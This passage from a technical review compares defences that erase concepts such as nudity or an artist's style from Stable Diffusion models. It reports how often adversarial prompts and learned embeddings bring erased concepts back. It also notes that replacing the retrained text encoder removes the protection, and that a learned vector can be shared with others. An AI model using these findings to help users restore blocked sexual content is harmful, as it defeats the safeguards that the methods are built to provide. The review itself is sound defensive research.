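| 30 | 78.57 s | 21.8 hours | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| 1 | 12.13 s | 3.4 hours | 28.87% | 19.92 |

Cutting the attack from 30 steps to one makes training only about six and a half times faster because the attack is only part of each iteration. If every attack step takes the same time, one step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of the iteration takes 9.8 seconds. A full 30-step attack would then take a little over a minute, far less than UnlearnDiffAtk takes for a single prompt.

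The faster version lets through about eight more prompts in every hundred. Unlike the one-step training that Mądry and colleagues tested, it didn't fail outright against a multi-step attack. A developer who wants to try several settings might reasonably accept the loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues recommend the 30-step attack when robustness matters more than computing time.

### Styles, objects and layers

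AdvUnlearn did better on concepts with a clear name. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ESD on Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, again with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
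| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

AdvUnlearn was better than ESD in every row on both measures, and its CLIP scores were also higher, at 0.305 to 0.308. For these concepts, unlike for nudity, robustness did not reduce quality. ScissorHands matched AdvUnlearn's 6% for churches, but its FID was 68.02. Zhang and colleagues also show that the model can still follow the rest of a prompt after erasure. When they asked for a garbage truck in a parking lot, it drew the parking lot without the truck.

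The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 layers, and Zhang and colleagues tested how many they needed to train. For nudity, training only the earliest layers gave too little protection. Robustness improved as they trained more layers, starting from the first, while the CLIP score fell slightly. For styles and objects, training the first layer alone was enough.

The AdvUnlearn paper concludes that nudity is harder to erase robustly. This is probably because a prompt can imply nudity in many ways without using any particular word, and the encoder combines word meanings gradually over its layers. The first layer works on token embeddings that are still almost independent of each other, which may be enough for "church" but not for a description that is sexual only when taken as a whole.

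### Moving the encoder to other models

Zhang and colleagues installed the nudity encoder trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community models, DreamShaper and Protogen, without any further training:

| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
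| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The transfer worked very well for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which closely resembles version 1.4. The other two models lost much of the benefit, and DreamShaper still produced nudity for more than half of the prompts. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder on the predictions of one denoising network. A network later trained on other pictures may respond differently to the same embedding, so an embedding that is harmless in version 1.4 may not be harmless in the other network. Zhang and colleagues write that the encoder remains effective for such models, which overstates the result for DreamShaper.

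The *AdvUnlearn* text encoder protects a model only while it stays in place. The denoising network is unchanged and the encoder is a separate file (492 MB for the Van Gogh version on OPTML Group's Hugging Face page), so anyone with the weights can replace it with the original encoder.

### Learned embeddings

AdvUnlearn is much weaker against the learned embeddings of Concept Inversion. Zhang and colleagues tested it alongside UnlearnDiffAtk and two other searches for typed prompts, PEZ and PH2P:

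| Erased concept | PEZ | PH2P | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3.52% | 5.63% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 2% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 0% | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 0% | 2% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 4% | 6% | 8% | 44% |

Concept Inversion's learned embeddings brought back nudity in 39.44% of cases and the other concepts in 24% to 48%. The gap between the two attacks is largest for Van Gogh's style, where AdvUnlearn had looked safest and Concept Inversion's success rate is 14 times as high as UnlearnDiffAtk's. Concept Inversion also takes less work per prompt, because a learned vector can be reused in many prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk has to search again for each one. One person could therefore find a vector and share it with others who have the model.

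Zhang and colleagues give two explanations: the search space for a learned vector is larger, and textual inversion can represent objects that a model was never trained on.

Concept Inversion beats the typed attacks because it searches a larger space, but this doesn't explain why the training helped so little, since AdvUnlearn's own attack also searches the continuous space. The length of the search may matter more. During training, the attack takes 30 steps from a random starting point and always keeps the concept's name in the prompt. Concept Inversion continues until the error has almost stopped falling, uses several pictures and doesn't need the name. It can therefore reach embeddings that the training attack never came near.

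It is harder to argue here that the learned vector teaches the model something new, because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoising network unchanged. The network can still draw a church or a parachute, so the vector only has to make the altered encoder produce a text embedding that the network responds to. The vector may add some detail of its own, but the original model could draw all six concepts without it.

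The weakness also appears in a later test. In *BARRIER*, UnlearnDiffAtk brought back nudity in AdvUnlearn 3.40% of the time, and Concept Inversion did so 66.31% of the time. The rates for the original model were 90.27% and 94.73%, respectively.

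## STEREO, S-GRACE and AEGIS: choosing which embeddings to train against

A model trained to resist one adversarial embedding may still respond to many others, as AdvUnlearn's results under Concept Inversion suggest. Training against more embeddings takes longer and tends to damage ordinary pictures more, so several groups have looked for better ways to choose the embeddings. STEREO collects a varied set before the final erasure, S-GRACE uses the concept's meaning to guide the search, and AEGIS also changes the target that the model learns to imitate.

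### Weak points throughout the embedding space

In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) examined how widespread adversarial embeddings are. They searched among text embeddings, mainly with an ESD model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased. Some searches started close to a prompt asking for the style, and others from random strings of characters. In every region they sampled, they found a nearby embedding that brought the style back. They report that the other erased models behaved the same way.

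Searches that started close to the prompt moved away from it, more so in the erased model than in the original. Pham and colleagues had likewise found that ESD blocked the region around Van Gogh's name but left more distant routes open.

Without an attack, a classifier found Van Gogh's style in 3.4% of the ESD model's pictures and 0.8% of AdvUnlearn's. The learned text embeddings raised these figures to 99.8% and about 92%. AdvUnlearn could offer little protection in this test because the attack bypassed the text encoder, the only part that the method trains.

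Beerens and colleagues also tested typed prompts, which do pass through AdvUnlearn's encoder. Their attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 33.0% of pictures and churches in 57.0%, compared with 2.8% and 1.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk in the same test. Their attack reached 39.2% for nudity, but this result is much less informative because the classifier flagged nudity in 38.4% of pictures made without an attack.

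They conclude that erased models are vulnerable almost everywhere in the embedding space. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since they sampled a limited number of starting points in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. But the experiment shows that a defence can't rely on closing off a small region around the concept's name.

Beerens and colleagues also compared activity inside the denoising network during image generation. When the erased models received a plain request for a Van Gogh painting, their internal activity stayed fairly close to the original model's, even though the pictures lacked the style. Successful attack prompts brought the style back, but the activity they produced was as different from the original's as the activity for an unrelated prompt about a sports car. The researchers take this as evidence that erasure changes how the network responds to text embeddings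 without removing what it has learned. They tested only one style this way, so it's unclear whether the same holds for nudity or objects.

### STEREO's two stages

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for adversarial embeddings from the final erasure. In the first stage, it erases the concept by name and then learns a token embedding that brings it back, much as Concept Inversion does. It stores this embedding, erases the concept again with the embedding included, and starts another search. The stored embeddings should no longer work, so each new search has to find a different way to bring the concept back.

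The second stage goes back to the original model and erases the concept once, using all the stored vectors. Training steers the model away from these vectors and towards an anchor, a harmless concept that the model should keep, to limit the damage to other pictures. Starting again from the original model should also help, because the final weights don't include the changes made by the first stage's repeated erasures.

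AdvUnlearn uses each vector for only one update. STEREO searches much further from the concept's name, and its final training uses all the vectors it found.

RECE and Dark Miner repeat the search in other ways. RECE builds on Unified Concept Editing, which edits cross-attention weights. After each edit, RECE calculates an embedding that makes the edited layers respond as the original layers did to the concept, then edits the weights again to neutralise it. It calculates both the embedding and the new weights directly, without a long series of gradient steps. Dark Miner repeatedly searches for the embeddings most likely to produce the concept, checks whether they do, and trains the model not to generate the concept from them.

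### The quality of the search

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) attributes weak defences to training attacks that find poor embeddings. Averaging the prediction error over many denoising steps and draws of noise would slow the search, so defences estimate the average from very few samples. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample at each search step, and RACE uses one sample for the whole search.

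To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues took three ESD models whose erasure they had stopped halfway, for Van Gogh's style, nudity and churches. They ran ten-step searches with 100 samples, ten samples or one, and generated 100 pictures per concept with each type of search. The CLIP score here measures how well the pictures match a description of the erased concept, so higher means a better attack. The last column gives the similarity to pictures from the 100-sample search, as measured by CLIP:

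| Search | Samples | CLIP score, nudity | CLIP score, average of three concepts | Similarity to full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 26.16 | 26.22 | – |
| As in AdvUnlearn | 10 | 23.35 | 24.97 | 0.644 |
| As in RACE | 1 | 22.64 | 23.79 | 0.606 |
| S-GRACE | 1 | 23.42 | 24.73 | 0.614 |

The fewer samples a search used, the less its pictures looked like the concept. S-GRACE, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, uses a single sample but almost matched the ten-sample search on CLIP score. It adds a term to the attack loss that keeps the search close to the concept's meaning:

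$$\ell_{\text{attack}}=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p_{\text{adv}},t)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left[1-\cos\big(T(p_c),T(p_{\text{adv}})\big)\right]$$

Here $p_c$ is the concept's name, $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered version that the search is improving, and $T$ is the original text encoder. The cosine is 1 when two text embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The added term is therefore zero when the embeddings of the altered version and the name point in the same direction, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

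The added term raised the average CLIP score by 0.94 but brought the pictures only slightly closer to those from the full search, from 0.606 to 0.614 (last column of the table). The CLIP score may also overstate the improvement, because the term rewards similarity in CLIP's embedding space and the evaluation uses another CLIP model.

### How S-GRACE erases the concept

S-GRACE trains the text encoder, like AdvUnlearn, but its erasure loss doesn't involve the denoising network at all. For one adversarial input, the main part of the loss is

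$$\left[1+\cos\big(T(p_c),T_\theta(p_{\text{adv}})\big)\right]+\alpha\left[1-\cos\big(T(p_{\text{adv}}),T_\theta(p_{\text{adv}})\big)\right]$$

where $T_\theta$ is the encoder in training. The first bracket pushes the new embedding of the adversarial input away from the original embedding of the concept. The second keeps it similar to the embedding that the same input had before training. Together they are meant to turn the concept into something related but harmless, which Yin and colleagues call a surrogate.

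The compromise between the two brackets is easy to calculate. Let $a$, $b$ and $u$ be $T(p_c)$, $T(p_{\text{adv}})$ and $T_\theta(p_{\text{adv}})$, each scaled to length 1. The loss is then

$$1+\alpha-u\cdot(\alpha b-a)$$

and it is smallest when $u$ points in the direction of $\alpha b-a$. Suppose the adversarial input originally had a cosine of 0.9 with the concept. With $\alpha=1.2$, the value Yin and colleagues use, the ideal new embedding has a cosine of about 0.15 with the concept and 0.57 with its own former embedding. It has lost most of its similarity to the concept and kept a good part of its other content.

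With $\alpha=0$, the best direction would be $-a$ for every adversarial input, whatever else the input meant. When Yin and colleagues tried this, the model resisted every attack by UnlearnDiffAtk but became useless, with its FID rising to 91.12.

A further term in the loss keeps the embeddings of 16 anchor prompts unchanged. GPT-4 supplies these by listing words that often appear alongside the concept but are unrelated to it. Yin and colleagues removed or changed each part in turn when erasing nudity:

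| Version | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| No guidance by meaning | 73.94% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
| Guidance five times as strong | 37.32% | 30.97 | 11.98 |
| No link to the former embedding ($\alpha=0$) | 0.00% | 16.04 | 91.12 |
| No anchor prompts | 0.00% | 16.70 | 87.27 |
| Twice as many adversarial embeddings | 11.97% | 29.21 | 15.96 |
| Anchor prompts from Llama 3 | 23.94% | 29.37 | 15.26 |

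Without semantic guidance, S-GRACE was hardly more robust than plain ESD. Doubling the number of adversarial embeddings prevented only one more successful attack across 142 prompts and slightly worsened the images. In this method, at least, the quality of the embeddings mattered far more than their number. The choice of language model also made a large difference, as almost twice as many attacks succeeded when Llama 3 wrote the anchor prompts.

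S-GRACE erases one concept in four minutes. Training AdvUnlearn took Zhang and colleagues about 21.8 hours, although the hardware may differ. S-GRACE saves time because its erasure steps run only the text encoder and it needs four rounds of eight adversarial embeddings.

### S-GRACE's results

S-GRACE was more robust than AdvUnlearn and STEREO in the nudity test, which used 142 prompts from I2P:

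| Method | No attack | Prompting4Debugging | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75% | 19.72% | 16.90% | 21.13% | 29.30 | 15.04 |
| STEREO | 3.52% | 29.58% | 7.75% | 30.99% | 30.23 | 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | 2.11% | 14.79% | 5.63% | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 18 times against S-GRACE, compared with 30 times against AdvUnlearn. On violence, it succeeded 37.62% of the time against S-GRACE and 68% against RACE. On illegal activity, it still succeeded against S-GRACE 73.47% of the time. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex meaning of such concepts, which also limits a method that relies on the meaning of a concept's name to steer it.

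None of the attacks recovered Van Gogh's style. Across churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded at most 4% of the time. Yin and colleagues write that S-GRACE achieves this robustness for objects "without compromising image generation utility", but their own figures don't quite support this, because AdvUnlearn had better FID and CLIP scores for all four objects. The differences are modest; for churches, for example, AdvUnlearn's FID was 14.94 and S-GRACE's was 15.97.

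As with AdvUnlearn, the protection can transfer to another model that uses the same text encoder, and restoring the original encoder removes it.

### AEGIS and its three distances

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the target that the model learns to imitate. ESD calculates its target from one word, such as "nudity", although "naked", "sexual" and "erotic" can produce similar images. Li and colleagues treat these words as one class, and suspect that erasing a word at the edge of the class leaves much of the rest intact.

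They test this with three distances between noise predictions, all measured at step $T$, where the latent is pure noise:

$$d_0(i,j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T,c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T,c_j)\rVert_2^2$$

$$d_1(i,j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T,c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T,c_j)\rVert_2^2$$

$$d_2(i,j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T,c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_T,c_j^{\text{adv}})\rVert_2^2$$

As before, $\theta^*$ is the original model and $\theta$ the erased one. The first distance, $d_0$, measures how closely related two words are in the original model. The second, $d_1$, compares the erased model with the original, so for a single word it measures how far erasure has moved the prediction. The third, $d_2$, compares a plain word with an adversarial prompt for the concept, both in the erased model.

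In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", $d_1$ grew for "nudity" and "naked" but changed little for the other three, so the erasure evidently had little effect on words beyond the nearest synonym.

The values of $d_2$ stayed small for all five words, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of vulnerability. They reason that a successful attack makes the erased model predict roughly what the original model predicted for the concept. If this prediction is still close to the erased model's prediction for the plain word, the attack needs to change the prediction only a little. But a failed attack could also produce a small $d_2$, because the erased model would then treat the adversarial prompt much like the erased word. The distance is therefore meaningful only alongside the attack's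 success rate, which was 76.05% for the ESD model.

Li and colleagues also show why the choice of target limits how far erasure can move a prediction. Suppose the original prediction for the concept lies at a distance $\sqrt{\Delta}$ from the target, and training brings the new prediction to within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the target. The prediction must then have moved by at least $\sqrt{\Delta}-\sqrt{\delta}$, so

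$$d_1\ge\left(\sqrt{\Delta}-\sqrt{\delta}\right)^2$$

In the invented ESD example, the original prediction was 0.5 and the target was −0.1, so they were 0.6 apart. If training gets within 0.1 of the target, the prediction has moved by at least 0.5, and $d_1$ is at least 0.25. Getting equally close to a more distant target would guarantee a larger move.

### An adversarial target

AEGIS searches for a separate embedding, $c'$, from which to calculate the target. The program looks for an embedding whose prediction in the original model is close to two others: the original model's prediction for the concept's name and the current model's prediction for the same name. It then puts $c'$ into the ESD target in place of the name:

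$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

The current model changes during training, so $c'$ has to change with it. AEGIS also trains against an ordinary adversarial embedding, as AdvUnlearn does. To save time, AEGIS updates both vectors by only one step per iteration and continues from them in the next, whereas AdvUnlearn starts each attack from scratch.

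The adversarial target greatly improved two existing methods. Li and colleagues applied it to ESD and to the version of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoising network:

| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| ESD with adversarial target | 6.38% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn (denoising network) | 15.45% | 64.79% |
| AdvUnlearn (denoising network) with adversarial target | 1.41% | 5.63% |

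Their explanation is that $c'$ lies near the centre of the class, so moving away from it affects all the related words. The results are more convincing than this explanation. The sum of two squared distances is smallest halfway between the two predictions. Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for the name, and the model in training has already reached ESD's target of −0.1. The halfway point is 0.2, which is also the prediction without a prompt, so the new target would be 0.2 − (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.2, which is milder than ESD's. In practice the search adjusts only one token embedding in small steps and may never reach the halfway point, but the formula alone doesn't explain the improvement.

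### Reducing the conflict between erasing and retaining

AdvUnlearn protects ordinary pictures with a retain set, and its results depended heavily on which prompts the set contained. AEGIS instead penalises the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones, which requires no data and can't teach the model the concept again. Kim and colleagues tried a penalty on weight changes with RACE and lost almost half of the added robustness, so AEGIS also controls when the penalty applies.

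Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the penalty, which is simply the difference between the current and the original weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If $g_e\cdot g_r$ is negative, the erasure step would carry the weights further from the original along the direction in which they have already moved. Only in this case does AEGIS add a correction:

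$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{g_e\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2}\,g_r$$

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_e=(3,-4)$ and $g_r=(0,2)$. The product $g_e\cdot g_r$ is −8 and $\lVert g_r\rVert_2^2$ is 4, so with $\omega=1$ the corrected gradient is $(3,-4)+2\times(0,2)=(3,0)$. The first weight gets its full erasure update, and the second, which had already moved away from its original value, stays where it is. With $\omega=0.5$ the result is $(3,-2)$, so the second weight moves half as far as it would without the correction. AEGIS starts with $\omega=0$ to give erasure priority and raises $\omega$ during training.

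Li and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the correction doesn't stop the erasure loss from reaching a minimum, except where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. One of the conditions is that the loss is convex, which is generally untrue of neural networks, so the experiments carry more weight here too. They removed the parts of AEGIS one by one when erasing nudity:

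| Version | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| Without the adversarial target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |
| With a COCO retain set instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| Without the gradient correction | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| With $\omega=1$ from the start | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |

The adversarial target accounts for most of the robustness, and removing it barely changed image quality. The gradient correction improved both. Replacing the retain set with the weight penalty mainly improved image quality.

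### AEGIS compared with STEREO and AdvUnlearn

Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with other methods that train the denoising network. It did better than STEREO on every measure:

| Erased concept | Method | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| Nudity | AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
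| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 48% | 30% | 24% | 20.42 | 0.281 |
| Van Gogh's style | AEGIS | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.25 | 0.310 |
| Church | STEREO | 42% | 28% | 18% | 20.57 | 0.284 |
| Church | AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 | 0.305 |

The comparison with AdvUnlearn is less fair because Li and colleagues use the early version that Zhang and colleagues abandoned. The row for nudity seems to mix the two versions, since the success rate of 64.79% belongs to the early one but the FID of 19.34 and the CLIP score of 0.290 match the final one. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, AEGIS is clearly better than the final version's published results on nudity (8.45% versus 21.13%), equal on churches (6% each) and worse on Van Gogh's style (12% versus 2%).

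AEGIS was also less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity was 26.76%. AEGIS still beat the other methods tested on that model. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make concepts harder to separate.

### Learned embeddings and conflicting scores

These comparisons all use typed prompts. *BARRIER* adds Concept Inversion, and there the choice of training embeddings makes a dramatic difference. All the results are for nudity:

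| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept Inversion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 | 29.27 |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 30.23 |

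AdvUnlearn resists both typed attacks marginally better than STEREO, so a developer who ran only those attacks would probably choose it. But Concept Inversion recovers nudity in AdvUnlearn about two thirds of the time and in STEREO hardly ever. STEREO had an advantage because its first stage looks for the same kind of vector that Concept Inversion learns. The comparison also follows the STEREO paper's test set-up. However, Concept Inversion runs a new search on the finished model, so the result shows more than resistance to the vectors STEREO had already collected.

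There is no comparable evidence for the other two methods. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to Concept Inversion, and the main tests of AEGIS include only typed attacks.

AdvUnlearn's scores in *BARRIER* differ considerably from those in the AdvUnlearn paper, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 21.13% of the time and Concept Inversion 39.44%. *BARRIER* doesn't discuss the difference, but the prompts are a likely cause. Nearly all of *BARRIER*'s percentages correspond to a whole number of successes out of 95, the number of nudity prompts in the original Ring-A-Bell test, while 21.13% corresponds to 30 out of 142. Zhang and colleagues also used only prompts that produced nudity in the original model. In *BARRIER*, the original model produced nudity for 74.73% of prompts without an attack, so some of the prompts may have been harder to exploit.

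This can't be the whole explanation, because Concept Inversion's success rate differs in the opposite direction. The vector it learns depends on the example pictures and how long the search runs, so that test probably also varied between the two papers.

STEREO's scores are no more stable. These are the success rates of UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity in three papers:

| Source | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
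|---|---|---|---|
| *BARRIER* | 43.15% | 3.40% | 4.21% |
| Yin and colleagues | 80.00% | 21.13% | 30.99% |
| Li and colleagues | 73.24% | 64.79% (denoising network) | 14.08% |

For Van Gogh's style the disagreement is even harder to explain. Yin and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% for STEREO and Li and colleagues measured 30%, although both report 36% for ESD. At least two of these papers retrained or retested some of the competing methods, and a defence may do worse when people who didn't develop it train or test it. The differences between defences within one paper are more trustworthy than the percentages, but even those can depend on how carefully the competing methods were trained.

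In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha and colleagues also found STEREO consistently among the more robust methods for erasing nudity and artists' styles. It withstood both Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, but an erased concept could return under Ring-A-Bell, possibly because Ring-A-Bell strengthens the concept in an ordinary prompt, while the vectors STEREO collects are learned by a different kind of search.

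### What STEREO costs

STEREO's robust erasure does some damage to other pictures. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a competing method for narrow concepts such as a particular kind of truck, concludes that STEREO resists Concept Inversion but lowers image quality. In the tests by Li and colleagues, STEREO had the lowest CLIP score of all the methods compared for both nudity and Van Gogh's style, meaning that its pictures followed their prompts least closely. However, its FID for nudity was only slightly higher than ESD's.

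Yin and colleagues found that STEREO reduced image quality most clearly when it erased Van Gogh's style. Its FID was 16.19, the highest of the eight erasure methods they compared and well above the original model's 14.05. S-GRACE and Receler blocked every typed attack, as STEREO did, but had lower FIDs of 13.87 and 15.07.

For nudity, how much image quality STEREO loses depends on which method it is compared with. *BARRIER* reports slightly better FID and CLIP scores for STEREO than for AdvUnlearn, so a developer choosing between the two would gain protection against learned embeddings without losing quality on these measures. However, both scores come from everyday captions and can miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. Saha and colleagues found that several methods for erasing "garbage truck" left the model unable to draw a tow truck.

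## Robust erasure without a search for adversarial embeddings

The defences from RACE to AEGIS all search for adversarial embeddings during training. The search takes time, and the protection depends heavily on the quality of the search. Several newer methods omit it. Some retrain the text encoder on ordinary prompts, and others change how the denoising network behaves, though their developers still use attacks to test the finished models.

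### Moving unsafe prompts in the embedding space

Distorting Embedding Space (DES) trains the text encoder to map sexual prompts to embeddings that lead to harmless pictures. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung trained the encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in ordinary English.

The program first chooses a target for each unsafe prompt. It looks through the embeddings of all the safe prompts for the one with the lowest cosine similarity to the unsafe prompt's embedding. It then subtracts a fixed amount of the direction for "nudity":

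$$t_i=s_i^*-\alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

Here $s_i^*$ is the chosen safe embedding, $n$ is the embedding of "nudity", and $\alpha$ sets how much of $n$ to subtract. The method subtracts $n$ because even the least similar safe embeddings still pointed slightly towards "nudity". For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with $n$ = (1, 0) and $s_i^*$ = (1, 3). Their cosine is 0.32. With $\alpha=2$, the target becomes (−1, 3), and its cosine with $n$ falls to −0.32.

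The subtraction step provides most of the protection. With the safe embeddings alone as targets, prompts from four attacks succeeded 38.50% of the time on average. Subtraction reduced this rate to 0.52%.

Training then combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}+(1-\lambda)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{nudity}}\right)$$

The unsafe loss turns each unsafe embedding towards its target. The safe loss keeps the embeddings of safe prompts close to their original values, but constrains prompts less if they were already similar to "nudity". The nudity loss moves the embedding of the word "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt, to counter attacks such as Ring-A-Bell that rely on a direction for the concept.

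The safe loss is essential. With the unsafe loss alone, the average success rate was only 0.35%, but the FID was 106.34. Adding the safe loss lowered the FID to 15.77.

### An opponent that reads embeddings

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA) doesn't set a target for each prompt. *TEA* describes its training as an adversarial game, but the opponent is a discriminator, a small network that classifies text embeddings as coming from either a prompt with the concept or a safe one. The discriminator doesn't alter prompts or process images. AdvUnlearn instead trains against an attack that searches for an input that makes the model draw the concept.

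The training set for nudity has 50 prompts with five safe counterparts each, all written by GPT-5.3 Instant. One pair matches a topless woman in a garden with a woman in a summer dress in a garden. In each round, the program

1. trains the discriminator to tell the two kinds of prompt apart;
2. trains the encoder to make the discriminator mistake concept prompts for safe ones, with a penalty for moving the embeddings of safe prompts.

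TEA's developers support this with a bound from research on domain adaptation, which studies how to make a model work on data unlike its training data:

$$R_c\le R_s+\sup_{\eta}\left|\Pr_{e\sim D_s}[\eta(e)=1]-\Pr_{e\sim D_c}[\eta(e)=1]\right|$$

$R_c$ is the probability that a concept prompt produces a picture of the concept, and $R_s$ is the same probability for a safe prompt. $D_c$ and $D_s$ are the distributions of their text embeddings $e$. The last term is the largest difference that any allowed classifier $\eta$ can find between the two distributions.

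Suppose that 1% of safe prompts produce nudity, and that the best classifier labels 60% of concept prompts and 55% of safe prompts as "concept". Then at most 6% of concept prompts can produce nudity, which is the 1% rate for safe prompts plus the 5-point gap between the classifier's two rates. The bound holds because the denoising network is frozen and receives the prompt only as an embedding. If the nudity rate for concept prompts were more than 5 points higher than for safe prompts, labeling an embedding "concept" whenever it produced nudity would separate the two kinds of prompt better than the best classifier does.

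The bound gives little assurance against attacks because it concerns the average over a distribution of concept prompts, while an attacker looks for an unusual prompt that still works. A small discriminator may also miss differences that a better classifier would find.

The discriminator processes every word of the prompt because the encoder mixes information about "nude" into the vectors of the words that follow it. When TEA's developers applied the adversarial loss only to the words that name the concept, prompts from MMA-Diffusion succeeded 28.30% of the time instead of 1.20%. The wording of the safe prompts mattered much less. The rate was 4.00% when the safe prompts left out the nudity without mentioning clothing.

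### How the retrained encoders performed

Both methods resisted existing sets of adversarial prompts for nudity about as well as AdvUnlearn and did less damage to ordinary pictures. The rates are averages over prompts from several attacks:

| Base model | Method | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 78.04% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AdvUnlearn | 1.44% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
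| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DES | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AdvUnlearn | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DES | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TEA | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

The first three rows come from Ahn and Jung, who present the gap between DES and AdvUnlearn as a 63.9% reduction, although it is less than one percentage point. The improvement in image quality is the stronger result.

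The other rows come from *TEA*. Its FIDs are not comparable with those above. They probably measure the distance from the original model's pictures, since *TEA* lists no FID for that model. AdvUnlearn's success rates on the three prompt sets in its average are identical to those Ahn and Jung published for version 1.5, so TEA's developers probably copied them. TEA's lead of 0.04 points over DES is too small to matter.

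UnlearnDiffAtk is a harder test because it searches for new words to use against each model. In Ahn and Jung's experiments, it recovered nudity 18.31% of the time with DES and 19.72% with AdvUnlearn, which would be a gap of two prompts out of 142. TEA's developers report that their method had the lowest rate of the methods they compared, including DES and AdvUnlearn. When they erased ten celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 6% against each of the other two, a difference of one picture in 50.

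For celebrities, a low recognition rate can also mean that the model has stopped drawing faces. With one celebrity erased, a detector found a face in only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's pictures of that person. With TEA, it found one in at least 96.8% of pictures after the erasure of one, five or ten celebrities. With ten erased, the detector recognised those celebrities less than 1% of the time and other celebrities 82.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the others in the original model's pictures.

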